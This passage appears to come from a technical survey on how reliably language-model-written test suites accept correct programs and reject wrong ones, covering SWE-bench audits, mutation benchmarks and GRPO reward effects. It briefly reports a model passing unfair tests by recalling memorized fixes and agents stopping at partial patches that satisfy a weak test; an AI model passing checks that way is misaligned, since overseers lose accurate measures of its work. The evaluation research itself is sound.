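Attacks also miss some weaknesses that simple mutants find. For a benchmark of scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference's outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or replacing values with "not a number". The checkers for 5 of 40 tasks accepted clearly wrong results, although none of the attacks had succeeded on those five tasks.

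After an attack succeeds, a new test can be added to reject the wrong patch, but that test may also reject the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such tests for the SWE-bench tasks, and 105 of them gave a clear pass or fail on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 65 of these tests (61.9 percent). The errors Rajan traced in the tests included wrong import paths and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

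Running each new test on the reference patch catches this kind of error, but the test must also fail on the wrong patch. Rajan first had a model judge whether each test blocked the wrong patch, then ran the tests to check the verdicts. Of the 61 verdicts that a test blocked the wrong patch, 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches. In the run without the reference check, the judge considered 7 tasks repaired, and running the tests confirmed one.

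## Measuring whether a suite accepts correct programs

Suppose a developer checks suite D against only one correct program, Q. Q passes because it raises an error for year 0, as suite D requires. Suite D also rejects W1 to W4. It therefore looks perfect, with an acceptance rate of 1/1 and a detection rate of 4/4, even though it rejects P, which is also correct.

Accepting one reference solution is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If a suite rejects a reference known to be correct, at least one of its tests is bad. If it accepts the reference, it may still contain tests that only similar programs can pass. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a suite for the web server Caddy that accepted the reference patch and a wrong patch but rejected another correct one. Correct patches often differ from the developers' code, as did 45 of the 177 patches judged correct in a study cited by Wu, Feng and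 colleagues (2026) in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

Discarding suites that reject a reference solution still removes most of the bad ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models write suites for the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval+, using only the problem descriptions. They ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models rejected between 58 and 81 percent of the correct solutions. The suites that accepted the reference rejected about 5 percent or less of the correct solutions, but only 20 to 39 percent of suites accepted it.

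All these solutions came from two Qwen models. When the team used correct solutions from three other model families, false rejections by one group of surviving suites rose from 1.0 to 6.4 percent. Both sets of solutions had passed the same demanding tests, so the increase probably comes from differences in how the programs were written rather than in whether they worked.

### What makes a suite reject correct work

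Suites in this experiment most often failed to accept the reference because an expected value was wrong. In one run with Qwen2.5-14B, 115 of the 164 suites (70 percent) ran properly but contained an assertion that the reference failed, while only 15 crashed. The model chose useful inputs but got the expected outputs wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong value with the one the reference returned, the share of suites that accepted the reference rose from 21 to 69 percent, and those suites still rejected about 95 percent of the wrong solutions.

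Every suite that still failed required an error on some input that the problem description didn't mention. Suite D has the same flaw. If the reference happens to raise that error, as Q does, neither the check nor the repair will reveal the problem.

A test can also use an input that the problem forbids. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated tests for programming-contest problems from DeepMind's CodeContests dataset in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. For one problem, a generated input broke the stated rules, and only 12 of 25 correct solutions passed the new suite. The original dataset also contains invalid inputs. DeepMind produced many of its tests by mutating existing inputs, and *CodeContests+* reports that only 67.1 percent of those tests obeyed the rules.

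Time limits can cause a suite to reject correct programs when the generated inputs are very large. For another problem in the same study, only 2 of 17 correct solutions passed because most ran out of time.

Tests from software projects have other weaknesses, because developers usually wrote them to confirm one particular fix. Three tasks in SWE-bench Verified show what can happen:

- One issue asks that a date-selection widget in Django, a Python web framework, stop crashing on very large numbers. The test requires the exact result "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a fix could just as well return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates.
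- An issue for the code checker Pylint asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions fail at that import.
- An issue for the mathematics library SymPy reports one missing root in the function `nthroot_mod`. The developers' patch fixed three separate issues and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only what it was told about fails.

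### Estimating the rate of false rejection

The direct method is to run the suite on many correct programs. *UniCode* (2025) scored suites for 80 problems this way, using an average of 200 labelled solutions per problem, some correct and some wrong. *AetherCode* includes at least 5 correct solutions for each problem.

Five is enough to catch a very bad suite but not a moderately bad one. If a suite rejects a share *f* of correct programs, then

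$$P(\text{all } n \text{ correct programs pass}) = (1-f)^n$$

If a suite rejects 10 percent of correct programs (*f* = 10 percent) and is tested on five of them (*n* = 5), it has a 59 percent chance of accepting all five. Showing with 95 percent confidence that *f* is below 5 percent requires the suite to accept 59 correct programs in a row. The programs also have to be independent, since 59 copies of Q would give no more information about suite D than one copy.

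*Decided or Open?* (2026) looks for model-written patches that match the developer's fix exactly, apart from comments and spacing, and counts how many were recorded as failing. Such a failure points to a fault in the tests or in the setup that runs them. The check takes almost no effort, but it can't reveal a test that depends on details specific to that fix.

Comparing several correct programs can also help find the bad test. P and Q agree on 2024 and disagree on year 0, so a developer who compares their outputs would notice that year 0 needs a decision. Chambon and colleagues kept a batch of 15 inputs if at least two of up to ten human solutions gave identical outputs on all of them. *UniCode* takes a majority vote on each input separately. Either rule could keep year 0. For example, if most of the programs behave like Q, the vote makes an error the expected answer.

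Contest organizers prevent some of these problems by writing validators for the inputs and, where several answers are correct, checkers for the outputs. *AetherCode* uses both, and people reviewed them by hand. A validator wouldn't help with year 0, because the specification doesn't rule out that input. A checker could accept either `True` or an error for it, so P and Q would both pass.

Software issues seldom come with several known solutions, so Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and list everything the tests require. For each requirement that the issue leaves open, the models described a reasonable, correct fix that would violate it. For suite D, the open requirement is the error on year 0, and P is the fix that violates it. A task counted as overspecified if both models concluded that some such fix would fail the tests.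 The method flagged 89 percent of 112 tasks that human reviewers had already found overspecified, and 4 percent of 94 tasks that seemed fine to reviewers and that nearly all leading agents solved. Both groups were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline tasks.

To test the described fixes, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all of which had failed only the tests for the new behavior. A model then loosened only the suspicious requirements. The reference patch still had to pass the loosened tests, and the unrepaired code still had to fail them. Of the collected patches, 61 percent passed.

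That figure is an upper limit on how many patches were wrongly rejected, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the 417 patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

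Writing the alternative fix so that it differs from the reference only in the suspected detail would give stronger evidence. If someone confirms that the fix is correct and it still fails the test, the test is at fault.

### When solutions labelled correct fail new tests

All these estimates need programs that are correct. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) notes that "accepted" on a contest site is the site's verdict, not proof that a program is correct. In their work on CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues treat an acceptance rate well below 100 percent as a sign that the new tests have exposed bugs in supposedly correct solutions. That interpretation is plausible for CodeHacker, which validates its inputs, but it isn't true in general.

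Chambon and colleagues looked into what such a drop means. A language model wrote programs that generated new test inputs, and human solutions supplied the expected outputs. On 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of wrong solutions accepted from 8.27 to 2.11 percent. The average share of "correct" solutions accepted also fell, from 99.99 to 89.98 percent. The team then examined individual problems from a smaller sample by hand:

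| Problem | "Correct" solutions still accepted | Wrong solutions accepted, before and after | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 98.3% | 32.9% → 0% | Three "correct" solutions had bugs |
| 20 | 92.7% | 0% → 0% | A valid test exposed real bugs |
| 77 | 80.5% | 20.3% → 3.0% | A hard problem with details the old tests missed |
| 97 | 48.0% | 27.6% → 0% | An input broke the rules |
| 88 | 18.2% | 2.0% → 0% | Most tests conflicted with most "correct" solutions |
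| 67 | 11.8% | 5.3% → 0% | The inputs were too large for the time limit |

No wrong solution passes the new suites for problems 67, 97 and 103, so the three suites look equally successful by detection rate alone. The size of the drop in acceptance is a better clue, but the team also looked at which solutions failed which tests. If a few unusual solutions fail on a valid edge case, they probably have bugs. If a single test rejects many correct solutions, the test is probably bad. A large family of similar solutions failing together is harder to interpret, because they may share a bug or the test may have changed the problem.

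The team turned these observations into rules for its dataset. For each problem, it removed up to a limited number of new tests on which more than 20 percent of the correct solutions timed out or more than 40 percent crashed or gave a wrong answer. Then it removed supposedly correct solutions that still failed. Finally, it discarded any problem that had lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions, had fewer than five left, or had tests that still accepted more than 5 percent of the wrong solutions.

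After this cleaning, every remaining correct solution passes the tests by construction, so an acceptance rate of 100 percent on that pool gives no information about the tests. Measuring the acceptance rate properly would require correct solutions that were not used in the filtering.

### OpenAI's audits of human-written tests

Tests written by people have the same faults, even after careful screening. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Partly because of this screening, METR, which evaluates AI models, assumes in the main analysis of *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the benchmark rejects no valid fixes.

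OpenAI had already published an audit with contrary findings in February 2026. It covered 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of these tasks (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 49 of them, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, as in the Pylint case. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't ask for, as in the SymPy case. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

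The 59.4 percent applies only to hard tasks, and bad tests are one reason a task is hard. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23 percent of all 500. These percentages are shares of tasks, not programs, so a task can count as flawed even if its tests accept most correct solutions.

False rejection doesn't affect all models equally, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about this parameter from a later version of Django.

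OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 (27.4 percent), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

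This figure covers more than false rejection, because "broken" also includes misleading instructions and tests that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

Wrongly rejecting correct programs and wrongly accepting incorrect ones can cancel out in an average score. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) audited 138 Python tasks and found 28 whose tests required unstated behavior and 59 whose tests let a wrong solution pass. In 7 tasks, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The team repaired what it could and regraded 1,890 stored programs, of which 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0 to 91.2 percent, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

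### Scores that combine both rates

Neither rate is enough by itself. Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, is one way to combine them in a single number, but it depends strongly on the mix of correct and incorrect programs tested.

Suppose a suite accepts 90 percent of correct programs and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 programs are correct, the suite accepts 450 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, so a passing program is correct 90 percent of the time. If only 5 percent are correct, as might happen when a model attempts a hard task, the suite accepts 45 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so a passing program is correct only 32 percent of the time.

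When correct programs are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many wrong programs the suite rejects. Accepting every correct program would raise precision only from 32 to 34 percent. To reach 90 percent, the suite would have to reject about 99.5 percent of the wrong programs.

Precision can also hide a very low acceptance rate. If *p* is the share of correct programs among all those tested, *a* the acceptance rate and *d* the detection rate, then

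$$\frac{\text{correct programs that pass}}{\text{wrong programs that pass}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-d}$$

A suite that accepts 90 percent of correct programs and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones accepts correct programs at 9 times the rate of wrong ones. The suites that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for Chen and colleagues accepted only 18.6 percent of correct solutions but rejected 98.0 percent of wrong ones, so their ratio is about 9.3. Precision would therefore be nearly the same for both on any mix of programs, although the first suite rejects 10 percent of correct programs and the Qwen2.5-7B suites reject about 81 percent.

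The usual remedy is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and acceptance rate, which is low if either number is low. Qwen2.5-7B's suites get an F1 of 31 percent. However, F1 also depends on the mix of correct and wrong programs, and it does not directly count the wrong programs a suite rejects. In that experiment, 63 percent of the solutions were correct, so a suite that accepted everything would get an F1 of 78 percent. The best Qwen suites on the same problems, written by the 72B model, got 59 percent.

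The harmonic mean of the acceptance and detection rates avoids this problem:

$$\frac{2ad}{a+d}$$

On the original six leap-year programs, suite A gets 0, suite B 40 percent, suite D 67 percent and suite C 100 percent. Putting ten copies of each wrong program in the pool cuts suite B's precision to 6 percent but leaves this score unchanged. However, the score treats the two errors as equally serious, which may not suit the purpose of the tests.

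An all-or-nothing score gives a suite credit only if it accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one, so a suite can't make up for one kind of error by avoiding the other. *AetherCode* requires its own suites to meet this standard. On the original six leap-year programs, only suite C would get credit.

This kind of score is also very sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 1 percent of labels are wrong, independently of each other, and each problem has 25 programs, the minimum in *AetherCode*. About 22 percent of problems would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect suite would get no credit for any of them. The new tests for problem 103 would lose credit for rejecting three solutions that were labeled correct but had bugs.

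## Benchmarks that score language models as test writers

A benchmark for test writers gives several models the same tasks, runs the tests they write, and ranks the models by the results. ObligBench, TCGBench and QTestBench, which appeared in earlier sections, all do this. Other benchmarks differ in what they show the model and which programs they run the tests on, and both choices can change which model ranks first.

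Some benchmarks give the model working code to test. TestEval uses 210 Python solutions to LeetCode puzzles and measures coverage. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) uses 1,210 source files from 11 large Python projects and also counts the mutants that the tests kill. Tests by GPT-4o, the best model at the time, covered only 35.2 percent of the lines and killed 18.8 percent of the mutants, while tests by the top models on TestEval covered nearly every line. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ULT, a set of 3,909 Python functions with at least ten independent paths each. In *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a new test file, repairs a broken one, or updates one that no longer fits the code.

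Other benchmarks start from a description. *SWT-Bench*, by Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), gives the model a bug report, called an issue, and the faulty project. *SWE-Mutation*, by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), and *SWEPatchTest* are similar but run the tests on many more programs. *TestCase-Eval* uses algorithm problems. *TestSuiteBench*, by Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), gives the model a written specification and no code.

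| Benchmark | What the model sees | What it writes | Programs the tests run on | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestEval | a short Python program | tests for it | that program | coverage |
| TestGenEval | a source file | a test file, or the next test in one | that file and its mutants | pass rate, coverage, mutation score |
| ULT | a complex function | tests for it | that function and its mutants | correct tests, coverage, mutation score |
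| TAM-Eval | a source file and any existing tests | a new, repaired or updated test file | that file and its mutants | pass rate, gains in coverage and mutation score |
| SWT-Bench | an issue and the buggy project | tests that reproduce the issue | the project before and after the reference patch | fail-to-pass success, coverage of changed lines |
| TestCase-Eval | an algorithm problem | test cases | faulty solutions | fault coverage, fault exposure |
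| SWE-Mutation | an issue and the buggy project | a new or repaired suite | the buggy project, the reference patch and its mutants | issues reproduced, mutants killed |
| SWEPatchTest | an issue and the buggy project | a test suite | the buggy project, the reference patch and 82,579 other patches | all requirements met on the same task |
| TestSuiteBench | a specification | a full test suite | a reference program and its mutants | valid tests, mutation score |

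Liang and colleagues warn that comparing such scores without stating what the model was given makes it harder to judge test quality from them. A model given working code can copy the code's outputs as expected values, which a model given only a description has to work out. TAM-Eval also treats the current code as correct, so it doesn't penalize models for falling into the Regression Only Trap.

### Scores on mutants

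TestSuiteBench, from October 2026, covers 165 command-line programs with about 74 mutants per program, and each mutant breaks one requirement of the specification. Before counting the mutants a suite kills, Egashira and colleagues discard any test that fails on the reference program, so a suite can't score well by rejecting everything.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
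| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |

The models seem to understand the specifications, since the programs Claude Opus 5 wrote from them passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol experiment with the working program raised its share of valid tests to 98.4 percent but its mutation score only to 38.1 percent.

The weakness is in what the tests check. One specification requires a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Another mutant writes a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands.

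These mutants are hard to catch by design. The median reference suite has 679 tests, and 73 percent of the mutants fail exactly one reference test. A real mistake may break several things at once, so a score of 55.5 percent doesn't mean the tests would miss nearly half of real bugs. It also isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 18.8 percent on TestGenEval, which used different programs and mutants.

On TAM-Eval, GPT-5 was the best of six models. When it was allowed up to three attempts per task, 42.37 percent of its test runs passed, and it raised coverage by 20.8 percentage points and mutation score by 11.7. On SWE-Mutation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. When it wrote new suites in the Claude Code agent, it reproduced 40.4 percent of the issues and killed 71.7 percent of the mutants.

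GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 rank in opposite order on TAM-Eval and SWE-Mutation. On TAM-Eval, GPT-OSS-120B raised the mutation score by 8.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.9. On SWE-Mutation, with a simple agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 killed 36.2 percent of the mutants and GPT-OSS-120B killed 25.6 percent, the lowest of seven models. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, their mutants and the software around the models, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal.

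The ranking of models can also change within a benchmark, depending on the measure. On TestGenEval, GPT-4o was ahead of Codestral 22B on coverage and mutation score, but every test passed in only 7.5 percent of its suites, compared with 26.8 percent of Codestral's. The rest of GPT-4o's suites would have rejected the code they were written for if the failing tests had not been removed.

SWE-Mutation has a similar reversal. With the simple agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reproduced more issues than Kimi-K2 (20.6 against 14.6 percent) but killed fewer mutants (37.5 against 42.6 percent). A suite must fail on the buggy project and pass on the reference patch to count as reproducing an issue. The formula for killed mutants has no such condition, so as written, a suite that failed on every program would kill every mutant. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced only 10.2 percent of the issues, and some of its kills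 may come from suites that also fail on the reference patch.

Harder mutants widened the gaps between the models' scores without changing their ranking. Sun and colleagues also scored the seven models on mutants made by simple rules, where the models ranked first and sixth were only 3.3 points apart. On the benchmark's own mutants, which an agent wrote, the same two models were 30.4 points apart. Scores were lower on these mutants partly because the team kept only those that had survived more than three of ten suites written by a model.

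Mutation scores also depend on which suites a benchmark counts. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in five programming languages, reports one mutation score for all suites and another for only those that pass. The second score was higher for every model and language, and the difference reflects how often a model's tests fail to run or pass.

### Code the model may have seen before

Most of these benchmarks use public code, so a model may have been trained on both the code and its tests. It could then produce a strong suite by reproducing the developers' tests, without analyzing the program.

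Huang and colleagues tried to measure this. They searched a large public code collection, The Stack v2, for tests of their candidate functions. Functions with no such tests went into ULT, and functions with tests went into a second benchmark, PLT. Here are the averages for 12 models, with TestEval for comparison:

| | ULT | PLT | TestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 41.3% | 47.1% | 91.8% |
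| Statement coverage | 45.1% | 55.1% | 92.2% |
| Branch coverage | 30.2% | 40.1% | 82.0% |
| Mutation score | 40.2% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

Memorization could explain the gap of about ten points between ULT and PLT in coverage and mutation score. But the two benchmarks contain different functions, and functions that already have public tests may be easier to test. TestEval's high coverage probably has more to do with its short, simple programs than with memorization, since its mutation score is slightly lower than PLT's.

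Changing familiar code is another way to look for memorization. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models reached 79.3 percent line coverage on unmodified programs, but the quality of their tests fell substantially once the code changed. This drop is consistent with the models relying partly on remembered code, although a change can also make a program harder to test.

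Using recent code offers only limited protection against memorization. TAM-Eval uses files with a commit from the last few years, but such a file can still consist mostly of old code. TestGenEval, SWT-Bench and SWE-Mutation all draw on SWE-bench, whose projects are public. The OpenAI audit described earlier found that GPT-5.2 had partly memorized SWE-bench's fixes.

### The fail-to-pass criterion

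SWT-Bench scores tests by the fail-to-pass criterion, which requires a test to fail on the buggy code and pass once the reference patch is applied. A suite succeeds if at least one of its tests does this and none fails on the patched code. The criterion requires only the patch, not human-written tests, so Mündler and colleagues could turn SWE-bench's repair tasks into 1,983 test-writing tasks. They dropped 311 others because the reference patch didn't reliably pass its own tests.

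The criterion uses only one wrong program and one correct program. Suppose the buggy program is W1, which ignores centuries, and the reference is Q, which raises an error for year 0. A single test that 1900 gives `False` meets the criterion because it fails on W1 and passes on Q, but it also passes on W2, which is wrong about 2000. Suite D also meets the criterion, although it wrongly rejects P.

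*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a real case from SymPy, the mathematics library. SymPy printed certain fractions without the brackets they needed, which changed their meaning. The reference patch corrects the faulty check. A wrong patch simplifies the formula first, so that the faulty check never meets the pattern it can't handle. Three generated tests judge these patches differently:

- One test compares the exact output in two cases. It accepts the reference and rejects the wrong patch.
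- Another only checks that the output differs from the known bad output. It accepts both patches.
- A third expects the simplified formula. It accepts the wrong patch and rejects the reference.

Only the last test violates the criterion, although the middle one can't tell the two patches apart.

To see whether this matters for repair, the researchers gave generated tests to the coding agent OpenHands, running GPT-5-mini. They also had a model write plausible wrong patches for each issue. They called a fail-to-pass test *lax* if at least 20.2 percent of these patches passed it but failed the official tests, and *rigorous* otherwise. That cutoff is the median, so half of the tests are lax by definition.

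| Test given to the agent | Issues solved without it | Issues solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the reference patch | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The lax tests didn't help at all. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) gives one reason why a fail-to-pass test may be of little use. An agent with only one such test to satisfy may stop at a partial patch that passes it. In one issue, badly escaped text appeared on two pages, each with its own code, so fixing one page would not fix the other.

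A test that counts as rigorous in this experiment can still reject correct patches other than the reference, because the cutoff counts only the wrong patches that the test accepts. The same paper's method has an agent write faulty versions of its fix and strengthen the test against them. It reached a fail-to-pass rate of 78.9 percent on a subset of SWT-Bench, but that rate does not measure whether the tests accept other correct patches.

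### SWEPatchTest

SWEPatchTest, from October 2026, adds many correct and incorrect patches to the fail-to-pass test. It began with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model rated the official tests, with a human review, which reduced the set to 849 tasks. The team then removed tasks on which a panel of test writers always met the fail-to-pass criterion, leaving 619 relatively difficult ones.

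The patches come from coding agents based on 23 model versions. After the team removed near-duplicates and limited each task to 128 patches of either kind, there were 27,749 patches labelled correct by the official tests and 54,830 labelled incorrect, an average of about 45 and 89 per task.

For task *i*, let *gᵢ* be 1 if the suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference patch, and 0 otherwise. Let *dᵢ* be the share of incorrect patches that fail the suite and *aᵢ* the share of correct patches that pass it. With *N* = 619, the four rates are

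$$\text{reference recognition} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad \text{joint validation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g_i = d_i = a_i = 1]$$

The last rate counts a task only if the suite gets the reference transition and every patch right. Runs that end without a clear verdict, for instance because of a timeout, earn no credit for acceptance or rejection.

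| Model | Reference recognition | Detection | Acceptance | Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 47.66% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 34.89% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 32.47% | 7.11% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 49.43% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 32.47% | 5.17% |
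| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.03% | 82.53% | 49.36% | 36.35% | 4.52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.89% | 80.53% | 44.62% | 40.87% | 3.88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 37.64% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6-sol ranks first in both joint validation and detection, third in reference recognition and fifth in acceptance. Claude Opus 5 has the highest harmonic mean of detection and acceptance, at 75.1 percent, while GPT-5.6-sol is fifth at 64.1 percent. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in joint validation, 57 tasks to 49, is not statistically significant.

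Kimi-K3 has the lowest average detection and acceptance rates of the eight models, but its suites reject every wrong patch on more tasks than any other model's. It reproduces the reference transition on only 33 percent of tasks, so on at least 16 percent of tasks its suite rejected every wrong patch but failed the fail-to-pass criterion. Many of these suites probably reject the reference patch too.

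Joint validation is an all-or-nothing score. Even a suite that judged 99.5 percent of patches correctly, with independent errors, would get all 134 right on only about half of the tasks, so the suites outside the 9.21 percent may still be useful. The acceptance rate of 50.20 percent is more worrying for using such a suite as a filter, because on an average task half of the patches labelled correct would fail its tests.

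### The Caddy case and doubtful labels

The suite for the web server Caddy, mentioned earlier, comes from *SWEPatchTest*. Caddy has a setting called `default_bind` that lists the network addresses where it accepts connections. According to the issue, Caddy won't start if the list has more than one address. The requested fix should still let individual sites override the setting.

GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that fails on the buggy code and passes with the reference patch. The test compares the addresses but ignores their order, which the official tests check, so it accepts a patch that they label incorrect. It also requires an error when the list is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejects a patch that they label correct. Across all the patches for this task, it rejects 66.2 percent of the incorrect ones and accepts 49.1 percent of the correct ones.

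The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list. Requiring an error for an empty list is the same mistake as requiring one for year 0 in suite D. But ignoring the order may not be a mistake. If order doesn't matter to users, the official tests are the ones that reject a correct patch, and the benchmark penalizes GPT-5.6-sol for failing to guess an unstated requirement.

Official tests that are too weak cause the opposite problem. They label wrong patches correct, so a good suite that rejects those patches loses points for acceptance. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), which generates extra tests to expose such patches, one in five patches counted as solving a SWE-bench task is wrong. The software that runs the tests can also fail. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found a SWE-bench task that was marked unsolved for all eight agents even though their patches had passed every test.

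SWEPatchTest's screening should have removed some of the bad tests. It dropped 270 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (37 percent) for quality, roughly in line with OpenAI's estimate that 30 percent of that benchmark is broken. But joint validation is more sensitive to wrong labels than the all-or-nothing score for 25 programs described earlier. With 134 patches per task, if 1 percent of labels were wrong, about 74 percent of tasks would have at least one wrong label, while average detection and acceptance rates would hardly change.

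### Choosing training examples by these scores

Scores based on partly wrong labels can still help select training data. SWEPatchTest trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to imitate recorded work by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The baseline learned from 1.9 billion tokens of bug-fixing sessions. Two other versions also learned from 2 billion tokens of test-writing sessions, drawn from the same collection. One version's sessions were selected by reference recognition alone, and the other's by the verdicts on correct and incorrect patches. A final version had 4 billion tokens of test-writing sessions selected by the patch verdicts.

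| Training data | Detection | Acceptance | Joint validation | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing only | 20.75% | 25.28% | 1.29% | 67.53% |
| Plus tests chosen by reference recognition | 59.00% | 43.98% | 2.26% | 69.47% |
| Plus tests chosen by patch verdicts | 64.37% | 50.27% | 3.23% | 70.24% |
| Plus twice as many chosen by patch verdicts | 72.14% | 51.62% | 3.88% | 71.84% |

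Most of the improvement in detection and acceptance came from adding test-writing sessions, regardless of how they were selected. Selecting them by patch verdicts instead of reference recognition raised detection by a further 5.4 points and acceptance by a further 6.3. Joint validation rose only from 14 to 20 tasks, and the team did not test whether the difference between the two selection methods is statistically significant.

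The models also became better at fixing bugs, but the selection method changed scores by less than one point on each of three repair benchmarks. Every version trained on tests had at least twice as much training data as the baseline. No version was trained on the same amount of extra bug-fixing data instead, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain in repair came from learning to write tests.

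## How errors in a reward suite reach the model being trained

When a suite's verdicts serve as reward, its mistakes can change the policy's behavior. In GRPO, a program's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the advantages depend only on *q*, the share of the group that passes:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

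A positive advantage makes a program more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

### A group of eight programs

Suppose the policy writes eight leap-year programs. P and Q are correct. Two copies of W2 are wrong in a subtle way, since they fail only on years divisible by 400. Four copies of W4, which returns `True` for every year, are plainly wrong. Here are the advantages under four suites:

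| Suite | Correct (P, Q) | Subtly wrong (2 × W2) | Plainly wrong (4 × W4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which makes no errors here | +1.73, +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| C without its test for 2000 | +1, +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D, which demands an error on year 0 | −0.38, +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| C with the wrong answer for 2024 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test for 2000, training reinforces W2 as strongly as the correct programs. It also discourages W4 more strongly than before, so the policy learns to avoid programs like W4 but picks up W2's bug.

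Suite D discourages P and W4 equally, and gives Q a larger push than suite C does. The total push toward correct programs falls from 3.46 to 2.27, and all of the remaining push goes to programs written like Q.

With the wrong answer for 2024, every program fails. All the rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. The same happens if every program passes. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker is accurate, and that a variant of GRPO called DAPO discards them.

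The formula also gives false acceptances the most weight on hard tasks. If all eight programs are wrong and one passes, that program gets an advantage of +2.65. A suite without errors would reject all eight and leave the policy unchanged.

### Random errors

The simplest theory treats a suite's errors as random. Every wrong program has the same chance *a* of passing, and every correct program has the same chance *b* of failing, whatever the program contains. (In this section, *a* is the false acceptance rate rather than the acceptance rate.) The average reward is then 1 − *b* for a correct program and *a* for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the difference matters:

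$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

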